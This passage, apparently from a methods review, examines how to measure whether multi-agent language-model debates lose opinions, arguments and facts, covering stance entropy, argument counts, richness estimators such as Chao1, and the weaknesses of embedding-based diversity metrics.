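Without confirmation bias, the spread of opinions fell by more than half, and the agents leaned towards the truth. They also tended to disagree with whatever statement they received, unlike most of the populations that discussed the ship. Chuang and colleagues suspect that training teaches models to refute false claims more than to endorse true ones. The wording may also have contributed, because every prompt presented the statement as a claim of "Theory XYZ", which makes even a plain fact sound dubious.

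The drift did not require interaction. When the researchers asked agents for their opinions ten times without letting them communicate, the answers also tended to move towards the truth. When all ten agents started out strongly convinced that global warming is a hoax, their mean opinion fell from +2 to −1.3, whereas averaging their initial opinions would have left it at +2. Stance entropy started at 0 in this run, so it could not fall even though the mean opinion reversed.

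Models that treat deliberation as averaging predict that agents' opinions stay within the range where they started. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that this holds for some language model families, but that in others the opinions leave that range because the agents are drawn towards a position of their own.

Most such studies need a classifier, and Chuang and colleagues also tested theirs. Three of the researchers rated 100 responses by hand, and the classifier matched their majority rating in 84% of cases. Most of the errors were off by one point, and they went in both directions, so they hardly affect the mean, but they affect entropy more. If a large group agreed completely and the classifier moved 8% of its members up one point and 8% down one point, the measured entropy would be 0.79 bits instead of 0.

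The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-3.5 is an old model, although GPT-4 showed the same lean on the five science topics. Questions with a known answer are also a special case, because few people would want to prevent a drift towards the truth, even though it is a loss of diversity by any stance measure.

### Few records of stances round by round

Most of the evidence on how models' opinions develop is qualitative, according to *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026). Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 report the distribution of stances after every round. Cau and colleagues do report it, and Wan and colleagues report stance entropy over three rounds. Ko and Geiping's ratings cover more turns, but only for two agents at a time.

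In the two-agent discussions in *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, the distance between opinions shrank for every model except Grok, whose stance also held in Ko and Geiping's debates. The opinions typically moved towards a point that depended on the topic, and most of the movement came in the first round. If such early movement is common, comparing only the first and last rounds of a long debate would attribute to the later rounds a change that was almost complete before they began.

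Positions don't always converge. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models with alignment training seek consensus even without assigned personalities, but *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* describes polarisation among agents that could choose whether to talk to an existing contact or a stranger. Who talks to whom may therefore matter as much as the models' tendency to agree.

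### Why stances don't count arguments

Stance entropy can fall because an agent introduces a new argument. Suppose five agents support closing the city centre to improve air quality and five oppose it because it would harm shops. One agent then points out that shops in a similar city gained customers after a closure, another proposes an exemption for deliveries, and all ten agree to close the centre. Stance entropy falls from 1 bit to 0, even though the discussion now contains more ideas. It would fall by the same amount if the five opponents simply gave in and the harm to shops dropped out of the discussion, as many facts did in Wan and colleagues' experiment.

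Stable entropy is just as ambiguous. If the two camps repeat "cleaner air" and "harm to shops" for twenty rounds, stance entropy stays at 1 bit, although the debate never goes beyond two arguments. To create a strong confirmation bias, Chuang and colleagues instructed agents to dismiss opposing information, so opinions remained about as spread out as at the start. This lasting disagreement doesn't show that the agents considered more reasons.

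The discussions about the ship also suggest that agents can disagree widely while varying little in what they say. When Mistral agents started at the two extremes, 21% to 23% of their attempts to persuade were unique, compared with 66% to 72% when they started evenly spread. These percentages count sentences, so a reworded argument would count as new. They also cover whole runs, including the time after the agents had converged, and agents with only two starting opinions received less varied prompts.

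## Counting the ideas, arguments and facts that survive

The words, embeddings and stances in a debate can all change while the reasons stay the same, so someone has to identify and count the arguments to find out whether agents are considering fewer of them. This is slower than computing a score, and the result depends on many small decisions about whether two messages make the same point.

### From a transcript to a list of arguments

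The counter splits each message into separate claims, leaving out greetings and thanks, and merges claims that make the same point. For every point, the counter then notes the turn in which it first appears and the later turns that take it up again. A short debate about the car-free city centre might give this record:

| Turn | Arguments in the message | New | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cleaner air | 1 | 1 |
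| 2 | Harm to shops | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Cleaner air, fewer accidents | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | Harm to shops | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | Slower ambulances | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | Cleaner air, harm to shops | 0 | 4 |

If Aₜ is the set of arguments in turn t, four measures follow from such a record:

new arguments in turn t = number of arguments in Aₜ that no earlier turn contains

cumulative curve: N(t) = |A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₜ|

coverage = arguments raised that are on a reference list / length of the list

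survival = share of the arguments from an early stretch that occur again in a late stretch

If a reference list contained these four arguments and two others, less noise and worse access for disabled people, coverage would be 4/6, or 67%. Of the three arguments in turns 1 to 3, two occur again in turns 5 and 6 and the one about accidents does not, so survival is also 67%.

Neither the cumulative curve nor cumulative vocabulary can fall. But if the merging works, the curve goes flat when agents repeat themselves in new words. Only measuring survival shows that the accidents dropped out. Even then, the agents may have stopped mentioning an argument because they had settled it, so the counter should also note whether anyone answered it before it disappeared.

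*A Hybrid Intelligence Method for Argument Mining* (2024) divides the number of key arguments by the number of comments. This ratio has the same weakness as the type-token ratio. It falls as a discussion gets longer, even if new arguments keep appearing.

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the portion of the possible valid answers that a system gives, so the result depends on the list of valid answers and the number of attempts. Models that repeatedly wrote about a famous physicist named only about 6% of the people on the corresponding Wikipedia page, most often Einstein. But if each reply is about one physicist, fifty replies can cover at most fifty names. When asked several times to prove that there are infinitely many primes, the same models gave only Euclid's proof. This is stronger evidence of low diversity, because a few attempts would have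 been enough to show some variety.

A reference list can also be incomplete. In key point analysis, a program summarises a collection of arguments as a short list of key points. *Overview of the 2021 Key Point Analysis Shared Task* (2021) describes a competition for which an expert wrote such lists without seeing the arguments. The expert appears to have overlooked some points that the programs found. An argument missing from the reference list adds nothing to coverage, but it still raises the cumulative curve.

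### When two arguments count as one

*An Empirical Analysis of Diversity in Argument Summarization* (2024) counts an argument as matching a key point if the key point summarises the argument or represents its essence, and both are on the same side. Under this rule, "Closing the centre to cars will not cut air pollution" can't be counted as repeating the claim that it will. The rule doesn't specify how broad a key point should be. "Harm to shops" and "harm to restaurants" could be two arguments or one argument about local business, so a study that reports a count also has to publish its list of key points.

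The easiest way to merge arguments is to set a threshold on the similarity of their embeddings. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) counts an idea as a repetition if its cosine similarity to any earlier idea is at least 0.8. But in Schaeffer and colleagues' comparison, at least a fifth of the reply pairs with different ideas also exceeded 0.8. At that rate, if the comparisons were independent, a new idea would have a 91% chance (1 − 0.8¹¹) of matching at least one of 11 earlier ideas. The cumulative curve would then flatten merely because later ideas had more earlier ideas to match.

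Entailment models judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two claims count as the same if each follows from the other, which separates a claim from its denial better than a similarity score does. But this rule also separates claims when one is more specific, even if many readers would treat them as the same argument. For example, "Closing the centre will cut air pollution near schools" implies that closure will cut pollution somewhere, but the general claim doesn't imply that it will do so near schools.

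A judge model can follow written criteria such as "ignore differences in detail", but its threshold for a match is hard to determine. In the 2021 competition, two programs produced an identical key point for one topic. One assigned 35% of the arguments to it, about as many as the expert's list implied, and the other assigned far more.

Human coders are the usual standard for checking these methods, yet they often disagree with each other. Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa measure agreement beyond chance:

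κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

| Source | What was compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *From Arguments to Key Points* (2020) | Eight people per argument, matching arguments to key points | Fleiss' kappa 0.44, Cohen's kappa 0.50 |
| *Quantitative Argument Summarization and Beyond* (2020) | People checking matches for survey answers and for reviews | Kappa 0.41 and 0.37 |
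| *Quantitative Argument Summarization and Beyond* | A program matching arguments to 5 or 10 key points | 75% and 79% of its matches were correct |

At a kappa of 0.44, if a fifth of all pairs of argument and key point match, one coder would confirm only 55% of another coder's matches (0.2 + 0.44 × 0.8). The 2020 figure might have been even lower if the researchers had kept the judgements of coders who agreed too little with the others.

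*Quantitative Argument Summarization and Beyond* also compared 70 automatically extracted key points with an expert's. Ten were essentially the same, 32 were related, 16 were remote and 12 were unrelated. The match rate was therefore 14%, or 60% if related points count as matches. *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by evaluating the grouping itself, including whether distinct themes are in separate groups and whether any key point is redundant. For counting arguments, the grouping matters more than the wording of each key point.

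### How much later turns add

*Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (Lai, 2026) measured repetition between arguments instead of whole messages. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, debated 71 motions in six languages, with eight turns per debate. Another model split each turn into one to four arguments. For every argument, Lai used embeddings to find the most similar one from an earlier turn, then averaged the similarity scores over the turn.

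Average similarity to earlier arguments rose during the debates, partly because later turns have more earlier arguments to resemble, so Lai also compared arguments with a fixed number of earlier ones. When people labelled pairs of English and Chinese arguments as new, related or repeated, their labels matched the similarity scores only weakly, although real repetitions were more common among the highest scores. The scores also can't distinguish repetitions from rebuttals. They may therefore help to compare large groups of debates, but they can't show which arguments to merge.

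The choice of embedding model can even change which group scores higher. Debates in Arabic, Spanish, French and Russian scored lower than debates in English with one of the three models that Lai used, and higher with the other two. Debates in Chinese scored higher than debates in English with all three, by 0.047 to 0.053.

Telling the agents to introduce at least one new argument, example, mechanism, effect or tradeoff lowered the similarity in every language. This suggests that the agents had more to say than they offered by default. But a new example for an old argument would also satisfy the instruction, and the average similarity doesn't show how often the agents did this.

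*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) measured what a second round of debate adds when all agents use the same model. Across about 61,000 observations, the median embedding distance between an agent's second argument and the material from the first round was 0.068, and only one in twenty exceeded 0.347, so a typical second argument was close to something already in the debate. A few of the distant arguments may still have been important, and a short but decisive objection may have an embedding close to that of the claim it disputes. New material was weakly associated with wrong answers. The paper suggests that new material is more common on difficult questions, so more novelty isn't always a sign of better reasoning.

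### Estimating the arguments that nobody has raised

Suppose 40 contributions to a debate each make one argument, and together they contain 12 distinct arguments. Six occur once, three occur twice, and the other three occur 12, 9 and 7 times. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) summarises this kind of distribution with Hill-Shannon diversity, the exponential of Shannon entropy. Here it is 7.4, so the debate is as diverse as one with 7.4 equally common arguments. The measure describes only what the speakers have already said.

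Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited number of sightings. Let n be the number of contributions, S the number of distinct arguments, f₁ the number that occur once and f₂ the number that occur twice. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next contribution makes a new argument is:

P(new) = f₁ / n = 6/40 = 0.15

A contribution picked at random from the 40 has a 6/40 probability of making an argument that doesn't occur in the other 39. This is a reasonable guide to how often an additional contribution would make a new argument.

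Chao1, which the statistician Anne Chao proposed in 1984, estimates the total number of arguments, including those that nobody has raised:

total = S + f₁² / (2f₂) = 12 + 36/6 = 18

Many arguments that occur once, compared with those that occur twice, suggest that others have narrowly escaped being raised. Other formulas give different answers for the same debate:

| Method | Estimated total |
|---|---|
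| All arguments equally likely | 12.4 |
| Dividing S by 1 − f₁/n | 14.1 |
| Chao1, adjusted for small samples | 15.8 |
| Chao1 | 18 |

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) bases its estimate on 1 − f₁/n, the expected share of future contributions that will fall into known categories. It applies this to separate answers from one model. The small-sample version of Chao1 replaces f₁² / (2f₂) with f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)), so it also works when no argument occurs exactly twice.

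A single coding decision can matter as much as the choice of formula. If a coder decides that two of the rare arguments are the same, 11 arguments remain, of which four occur once and four occur twice. Chao1 then gives 11 + 16/8, or 13, instead of 18. Human coders agree only moderately, so such decisions are common.

These formulas also assume that the contributions are independent draws from a fixed population. Speakers who respond to each other violate this assumption in several ways:

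- **They restate what they answer.** If the partner politely repeats each of the six rare arguments once, no argument occurs only once. Good-Turing then gives a 0% chance of anything new, and Chao1 gives a total of 12, although nobody has run out of arguments.
- **They avoid what others have already said.** If agents obey an instruction never to repeat an argument, every argument occurs once. Good-Turing then gives a 100% chance that the next contribution is new, even for the last argument the agents have. The basic Chao1 formula divides by zero.
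- **They change over time.** Suppose that all 12 arguments appear in the first 15 contributions and the other 25 only repeat them. The estimate is still 15%, but at that rate the chance of 25 repeats in a row would be 0.85²⁵, or less than 2%. The cumulative curve makes it obvious that the debate has stopped adding arguments.

Treating each run as one draw avoids much of the problem, because separate runs don't respond to each other. A version of Chao1 for such data uses the number of arguments that occur in exactly one run and the number that occur in exactly two. This requires many runs. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), which uses a related estimator to infer how much knowledge a model has not yet expressed, worked with samples of about 100,000.

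Even a good estimate would cover only what these agents could produce under these instructions. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* states this limit for its own estimate, which covers the ideas a given technique can find, not all ideas that exist. An argument the models never make doesn't affect the result of the formulas, so finding it still requires a reference list or human contributions.

### Facts that drop out of a discussion

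Wan and colleagues decided in advance what their agents could mention, so they knew the total. Their method, DelibTrace, uses GPT-5 to break a text about a disputed issue into short, verifiable statements and mark the ones that could influence a yes-or-no judgement. GPT-5 then forms four overlapping sets of facts, each representing what a person with partial knowledge of the story might know.

Each agent received one set of facts and an assigned answer, yes or no. It wrote an opening post that had to mention all its facts, then revised its view in three rounds after reading other agents' posts. In some groups agents read every other agent's posts, while in others they read only those of their neighbours in a chain or a tree. After every round, GPT-5 checked which facts the new posts contained.

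The issues were 1,044 news stories and 710 moral cases from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. On average, 8.2 of the 15.8 facts about a news story and 7.6 of the 11.8 facts about a moral case were critical. The table shows the share of critical facts that still appeared in at least one post after three rounds. It also shows the average length of each model's summaries in a separate test with 100 news articles.

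| Model | Moral cases, all read all | Moral cases, chain | News, all read all | News, chain | Words per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.2% | 27.3% | 87 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7% | 77.5% | 64.8% | 63.2% | 146 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 78.3% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 70.9% | 133 |

The reported loss of up to 72% comes from one model, GPT-4.1. The other two lost between 22% and 38%. GPT-4.1 also writes the shortest summaries, so some of its loss may be due to brevity.

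Reading other agents' posts caused GPT-4.1 agents to lose more facts. When they revised their posts about the news three times without receiving any others, the share of critical facts in their posts fell by 19.2 percentage points, compared with 67.8 points in the full discussion. But each agent had to write a single paragraph, so answering others left less room for its own facts. The researchers did tell the agents to keep their facts as far as possible. Removing the one-paragraph limit would show how much of the loss is due to lack of space.

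The prompt also prevented agents from recovering a fact once no post mentioned it. After the opening post, each agent received only its own previous post and the latest posts of the agents connected to it. Agents with the original facts or the full transcript could return to an earlier point, so these percentages may not apply to them.

Wan and colleagues also report losses of 60.5% to 84.8% in how well individual agents kept their own facts. These figures are misleading because they come from the Jaccard overlap between an agent's original facts and all the facts in its new post, which falls when the agent adds facts, even if it keeps all its own. In the moral cases, agents started with an average of 4.3 of the 7.6 critical facts. An agent that kept all of these and learned the rest would score about 0.57 instead of 1, which would count as a 43% loss. The group figures in the table don't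 have this problem.

### Lost facts and lost arguments

A group can lose facts without losing arguments. In one moral case, a woman asks whether it would be wrong to stop reminding her boyfriend to renew his passport and, if necessary, to go on their holiday alone. The share of its facts that one agent retained fell from 100% to 28.6%. Its opening post included the passport's expiry date, but its later posts did not. Its last post still included reasons on both sides, that constant reminders were unhealthy for the relationship and that the trip mattered to both partners, and it proposed one final warning.

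The agent had lost supporting details while gaining a consideration from the others. GPT-5's matching rule contributes to such results because it counts a fact as lost if a post supports it only partly. Across the experiment, the facts that survived were somewhat more abstract than those that disappeared, averaging 2.73 versus 2.33 on a five-point scale. Counting arguments as well as facts would show whether agents were discarding reasons or only making them less specific.

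Losing details can still change a judgement. GPT-5 rated the facts remaining in the group's posts as giving a seriously misleading picture in 64.5% of moral cases and 58.4% of news stories. In 100 clear-cut moral cases that a single model had answered correctly when given all the facts, the group's majority was wrong 19.2% of the time. Some of those errors may come from the answers the researchers assigned to the agents at the start rather than from lost facts.

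Stance entropy, the spread of the agents' yes-or-no positions, fell over the same rounds. But when the researchers told agents to be stubborn, their positions stayed much more varied, while the number of facts they kept rose or fell only slightly.

A mix of GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen agents kept 59.8% of the critical facts about the news. That is well above the share GPT-4.1 agents kept on their own, but close to the 56% the three models averaged in separate groups where every agent read every other agent. Most of the improvement may come from replacing some GPT-4.1 agents with models that keep more facts.

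Adding one agent that spread misinformation about the news reduced GPT-4.1's retention to 19.3%, from 32.2% for news in the main results. Wan and colleagues instead compare the 19.3% with 46.5%, the main result for moral cases, which makes the drop look about twice as large.

The human checks support the results for stances better than those for critical facts. Three annotators' judgements of an agent's stance matched the intended one in 98% of cases. When they chose which of two facts was critical, the match was 76.7%, compared with about 50% for guessing. When they judged whether posts expressed the facts an agent had received, the match was 90%.

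### Research proposals without a count of ideas

Chen and colleagues studied idea generation on 20 topics in AI research. Each discussion ended in one proposal with a problem, a hypothesis, a method and an experimental plan. Most settings had 50 sessions per topic, which gave 1,000 proposals per setting. The main experiments used DeepSeek-V3. Such proposals are well suited to counting because they could be grouped by hypothesis and method.

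The researchers instead embedded the proposals and calculated the Vendi Score (an effective number of distinct items), the average distance between pairs, and the average distance from the centre. They also counted distinct three-word sequences. Five doctoral students compared whole sets of proposals and chose the set with more diverse ideas. The majority choice matched the Vendi Score in 87% of comparisons and the two distances in 81% and 82%. This is good evidence that the scores can rank sets by diversity, but nobody judged whether any two proposals contained the same idea.

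The Vendi Score can't substitute for that judgement. In one setting, the 50 proposals on a topic had a score of 3.09 and an average pairwise distance of 0.185. The highest possible score at that average distance is 3.25, which occurs when all 50 proposals are equally far apart. The result therefore looks more like 50 slightly different proposals than three groups of copies. A reader still has to judge whether slight differences in an embedding amount to different ideas.

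#### Roles and leaders

Chen and colleagues compared five kinds of groups. The table gives the Vendi Score for all topics together and the average score within a topic.

| Group | All topics | Within a topic |
|---|---|---|
| First-year students as equals | 8.08 | 2.76 |
| A leader with two collaborators | 6.93 | 2.29 |
| Mixed seniority | 6.08 | 2.53 |
| No distinct roles | 5.57 | 1.66 or 3.09 |
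| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 2.20 |

Students produced more varied proposals than the experts on both measures. The effect of a leader is less clear because one within-topic comparison implies a score of 1.66 for groups without distinct roles, while another gives 3.09. A leader lowers diversity relative to the higher figure but raises it relative to both the lower one and the score for all topics together. These results don't establish that authority generally narrows the range of ideas.

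The label "senior" didn't narrow ideas by itself either. When all agents discussed as equals, groups of senior researchers averaged 3.02 and groups of junior researchers averaged 2.89. Chen and colleagues conclude that expertise narrows ideas only when combined with hierarchy.

In the groups with a leader, collaborators often deferred. They opened with phrases such as "Building on" in about 61% of sessions, and with open disagreement in fewer than 1%. They wrote much less than the students, 337 words per session compared with 1,203, but their messages were about as new relative to earlier ones as the students' messages were. The leader may have reduced the number of ideas partly by leaving the collaborators less to say.

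A model rated the experts' proposals higher for overall quality (8.50 out of 10, against 7.88 for the students'), but it rated the students' proposals as more workable. Careless work alone therefore doesn't explain the variety among the students' proposals.

#### Group size and communication

Enlarging the group from three agents to seven raised the average score within a topic from 3.09 to 3.32. Chen and colleagues divide these scores by the number of agents and describe the fall from 1.03 to 0.47 as a loss of efficiency. But the score measures variety among 50 proposals from separate sessions, and each session produces one proposal however many agents take part. There is no reason to expect that variety to grow in proportion to group size, so the falling ratio is weak evidence of how many ideas each agent contributed.

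The researchers tested communication by having agents write their first contribution without seeing the others'. This made the early discussion more diverse, but not the finished proposals. With DeepSeek-V3 playing senior researchers, the average diversity score was 2.67 after an independent start and 3.13 when agents could read everything throughout. With it playing students, the scores were 2.20 and 2.24. GPT-5.1 also scored lower after an independent start, at 2.53 compared with 2.82, although both scores were well above its 1.66 in a standard discussion. The study's conclusion that preserving independence consistently increases diversity is therefore too strong.

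#### Stronger and mixed models

Chen and colleagues' finding that stronger, more heavily aligned models add less variety doesn't hold for every kind of group. In groups of experts, GPT-5.1 scored 1.66, lower than both figures they give for DeepSeek-V3 (2.20 and 3.09). In groups of students, GPT-5.1 scored 2.87 and DeepSeek-V3 2.76, which is not a significant difference, so the assigned roles can matter as much as the model.

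Groups of students that combined DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had a Vendi Score of 3.40, compared with 2.76 for DeepSeek-V3 alone, and were more diverse on 19 of the 20 topics. A smaller experiment showed no such gain, but it had 25 proposals per topic instead of 50, which tends to lower the score. Mixing models also didn't add variety in Kong and colleagues' conversations without a topic.

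The proposals' titles are the most direct evidence of their ideas. Experts from different fields used 729 different words in titles totalling 10,411 words, while students used 958 in 6,146. Length can't explain the difference, because the experts used fewer different words despite writing more. In the sample of experts' titles on neuroscience, the experts kept recombining multi-scale modelling, synaptic plasticity and clinical use. The students' titles included attention, memory replay in the hippocampus, the timing of neural signals, and alternatives to the standard method of training neural networks. These samples suggest that the students explored more ideas, but the researchers chose the samples as representative, and finding out how many more would require a count over all the proposals.

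## Testing whether a metric follows the arguments or the style

Counting arguments by hand is slow, so it would help to know whether a faster measure can replace the count. One can test this by editing a text in ways whose effect on the arguments is known. A measure of arguments should change when someone adds or removes an argument without changing the style, but not when someone rewords the text or adds padding, remarks on another subject, or nonsense.

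### Edits with a known answer

Suppose two agents both write sentence 1, "Closing the centre to cars will cut air pollution." The table shows how three measures change if the second agent writes a different sentence. The embedding distances come from the invented example with two numbers per sentence, plus a third number for talk of opera.

| Second message | Jaccard distance | Embedding distance | Arguments in the pair |
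|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 again | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sentence 2, a paraphrase | 0.87 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Sentence 1 after "It is worth bearing in mind that" | 0.44 | 0 | 1 |
| Sentence 4, about harm to shops | 0.45 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Sentence 3, which denies sentence 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 1, plus a rebuttal |
| "Opera tickets are cheaper on Tuesdays" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Seven words of padding produce the same Jaccard distance as a new argument, and a paraphrase produces almost twice that distance. The embedding distance is suitably low for the padding and the paraphrase, but too low for the denial. Both distances are largest for the sentence about opera, which adds nothing to the debate. A string of random words would also get a Jaccard distance of 1.

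Dividing the effect of a new argument by the effect of rewording gives a simple score:

sensitivity = change after adding an argument / change after rewording

Jaccard distance is 0.45 for a new argument and 0.87 for a rewording, a ratio of 0.52, so rewording affects it more than a new argument does. The embedding distance is 0.40 for a new argument and 0.04 for a rewording, a ratio of 10, but these embedding numbers are invented. Real embeddings would have to be tested on real text to show that they can reach such a ratio.

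### Sets of replies that differ only in form

According to *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024), Tevet and Berant were apparently the first to systematically evaluate measures of diversity in generated text. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, they tested each measure on sets of texts whose diversity they had controlled.

In the content test, each crowdworker wrote five responses to the same prompt, making them as different as possible in content and structure. The worker then picked one of these responses and rephrased it five times without changing its content. This produced 100 sets of each kind for each of three tasks: ending a short story, replying to a Reddit comment and continuing a three-word prompt. Other workers rated how diverse each set was. The table shows how often each measure correctly separated the two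 kinds of sets, using the best possible cutoff. Guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | Story endings | Replies | Continued prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| Embedding similarity (Sentence-BERT) | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Human ratings | 95% | 81% | 89% |

Embeddings scored higher than word counts on every task, and people scored higher than embeddings, though by only two points on replies. The word counts did better than guessing because the workers could not hold form constant, and Tevet and Berant note that varying content without varying form is almost impossible. They therefore selected 3,000 sets from a larger collection of 6,000 so that distinct word sequences had no correlation with content diversity. On the replies in this selection, human ratings had a correlation of 0.7 with content diversity, and the best automatic measure had a correlation of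 0.6. A rank correlation can't go much above 0.87 when sets come in only two equally common kinds, so the human ratings did better than 0.7 suggests.

In a second experiment, Tevet and Berant had language models write the sets at different temperatures and checked which measure tracked the temperature best. The measure of distinct word sequences did, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.91, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 for human ratings, probably because temperature mostly changes form. Anyone who validated measures this way would have chosen the one that did worst on content.

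Human ratings also have limits. In pilot experiments, people rated a varied set as less diverse when its quality was low, and they struggled with sets of more than ten responses, so a single rating for a hundred-turn conversation would mean little. Results also depend on the kind of text. *PLDiv* (2026) proposes a new measure and tests it on the same three tasks with five embedding models. It reports consistently good results for replies and continued prompts, but not for human ratings of story endings.

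### Paraphrases and shuffled words

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala made the edits themselves in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*. They had models write sets of four sentences that all used the same few words, such as "dog", "park" and "couple". They then replaced some sentences with paraphrases of others, or scrambled the words. The table gives average scores for sentences written by GPT-4-turbo. Self-BLEU is reversed, so higher values mean more diversity in every column. The Vendi Score here is a variant that gives more weight to small eigenvalues.

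| Set of four sentences | Different contents, at most | Self-BLEU, reversed | Entropy of word pairs | Vendi Score from embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 79.5 | 9.52 | 2.67 |
| Three originals, one paraphrase | 3 | 73.4 | 9.42 | 2.35 |
| Two originals, one paraphrase of each | 2 | 64.2 | 9.60 | 2.08 |
| Two originals, two paraphrases of one | 2 | 63.3 | 9.66 | 2.08 |
| Original with all words shuffled | – | 96.8 | 10.23 | 2.72 |

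The Vendi Score falls as the number of different contents falls, and it is the same for both kinds of sets with two contents. Self-BLEU also falls, probably because the paraphrases had to keep the required words. The entropy of word pairs ends higher than it started, although the sets have half as many different contents.

None of the three measures detects that the shuffled sentences are worthless. Self-BLEU and entropy reach their highest values in the table, and the Vendi Score is slightly higher than for the readable originals. The researchers found that all twelve measures they tested gave low-quality sets higher diversity scores, on average, than high-quality ones. They conclude that nobody should evaluate diversity without also considering quality.

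They also checked how often each measure agreed with GPT-4o about which of two sets was more diverse. For readable text by GPT-4-turbo, Self-BLEU agreed on 73.5% of pairs and the Vendi Score on 80.2%. For nonsensical or shuffled text, Self-BLEU agreed on only 27.6%, and the Vendi Score on 81.1%. This gap is partly due to how they defined diversity, since they instructed GPT-4o not to count nonsense. GPT-4o agreed with five human annotators 80.6% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.45).

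One way to keep nonsense out is to count only valid texts. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) defines:

effective semantic diversity = number of valid texts with different meanings / number of all texts

A debate might consist of sentences 1, 2 and 4, the remark about opera, and a string of random words. If only sentences about the closure count as valid, the debate's score is 2/5, or 0.4. Like the type-token ratio, this score is comparable only between samples of equal size.

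### Negation and changed facts

Arguments often differ by only a few words, as sentences 1 and 3 do. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested how embedding models treat such pairs. Cao started with a collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and used a program to negate sentences from it. Cao then checked whether each original sentence was closer to its negation or to the other sentence in its pair.

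| Human rating of the original pair (0 to 1) | Negation closer than the other sentence |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 99.27% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 51.57% |
| 0.8 to 1 | About 23% |

The models therefore scored a negation as about as similar to the original sentence as a paraphrase that people consider roughly equivalent. For example, eight of nine models gave "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" a higher similarity to its negation than to "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and the ninth gave both pairs the same score.

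Negation can matter even less in a longer text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a 44-word sentence about grants, one with the extra words "very well". Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

Embeddings do contain some information about negation. Cao gave more weight to the numbers that best separated paraphrases from negations, without retraining the models, and reports a significant improvement. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) also reports a significant improvement, from further training on synthetic examples, with little loss on general tasks. Such corrections help in judging whether agents agree, as with the Grok messages that were similar in meaning while their stances stayed opposed. They help less with counting the considerations in a debate, because a claim and its denial concern the same consideration.

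A changed fact is an even harder test because no word such as "not" marks it. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) had a language model rewrite short texts from encyclopedias, scientific abstracts and stories in two ways. One version was a near-copy with a single false detail, such as beryllium in place of magnesium, and the other kept all the facts but changed the style. A small embedding model scored the false near-copy as more similar to the original than the faithful rewrite in 99.58% of 8,327 cases.

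On average, the false detail moved the embedding by a distance of 0.008 and the rewrite moved it by 0.173, so rewording had about 21 times the effect of changing a fact. If the false detail is treated as the new content, the sensitivity is 0.05. Length explains some of this. The rewrites averaged 574 words and the originals 116, and the gap between the two distances was almost twice as large for the most expanded quarter of rewrites as for the least expanded. All the rewrites were supposed to be longer than the originals, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would treat a rewrite of equal length.

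In another test in the study, the same model ranked a version of a text in a different style above a text with different content 99.87% of the time. An embedding can thus be excellent at telling subjects apart and still fail to detect a change within one subject. A metric for debates on a set question needs to detect such changes.

Adeola then trained the model to place faithful rewrites closer to the original than false near-copies, which raised its success rate from 0.42% to 29.37%. The training also made the model penalise omissions, which is a drawback for tracking arguments. Agents often return to an argument in shortened form, and such a model might treat the short version as different.

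### Style that looks like meaning, and the reverse

Embeddings can also be designed to focus on style. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics, using one embedding model trained on meaning and another trained on style.

| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance, meaning | 0.825 | 0.824 |
| Mean distance, style | 0.348 | 0.089 |
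| Vendi Score, meaning | 89.0 | 83.8 |
| Vendi Score, style | 3.3 | 1.57 |

The models' essays were far more uniform in style than people's but almost as spread out in meaning. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' essays, in which the models' main arguments were much less varied than people's. But the averages in *emb-diversity* pool all the topics. If there were ten equally common topics, nine out of ten pairs of essays would be about different topics, and the distances between them would be a poor measure of whether the arguments on a given topic varied. Averaging the distances within each topic would be fairer.

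*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) tested 21 measures that use embeddings. None did best on all three components of diversity examined, and measures computed from style embeddings could not capture diversity of meaning. Switching between meaning-based embedding models could also change how the measures behaved and ranked, so a result that appears with only one embedding model needs more support.

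### The blinded check of the 1,000-round conversations

Kong and colleagues tested whether the distances in their long conversations reflected meaning. Their 15 runs contained 1,500 ten-round windows, which form 1,124,250 pairs. They sorted these pairs by cosine distance into five equal groups and drew 40 from each, using no window twice. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 then read the 200 pairs without access to the distances, the names of the models that wrote the text or the purpose of the study.

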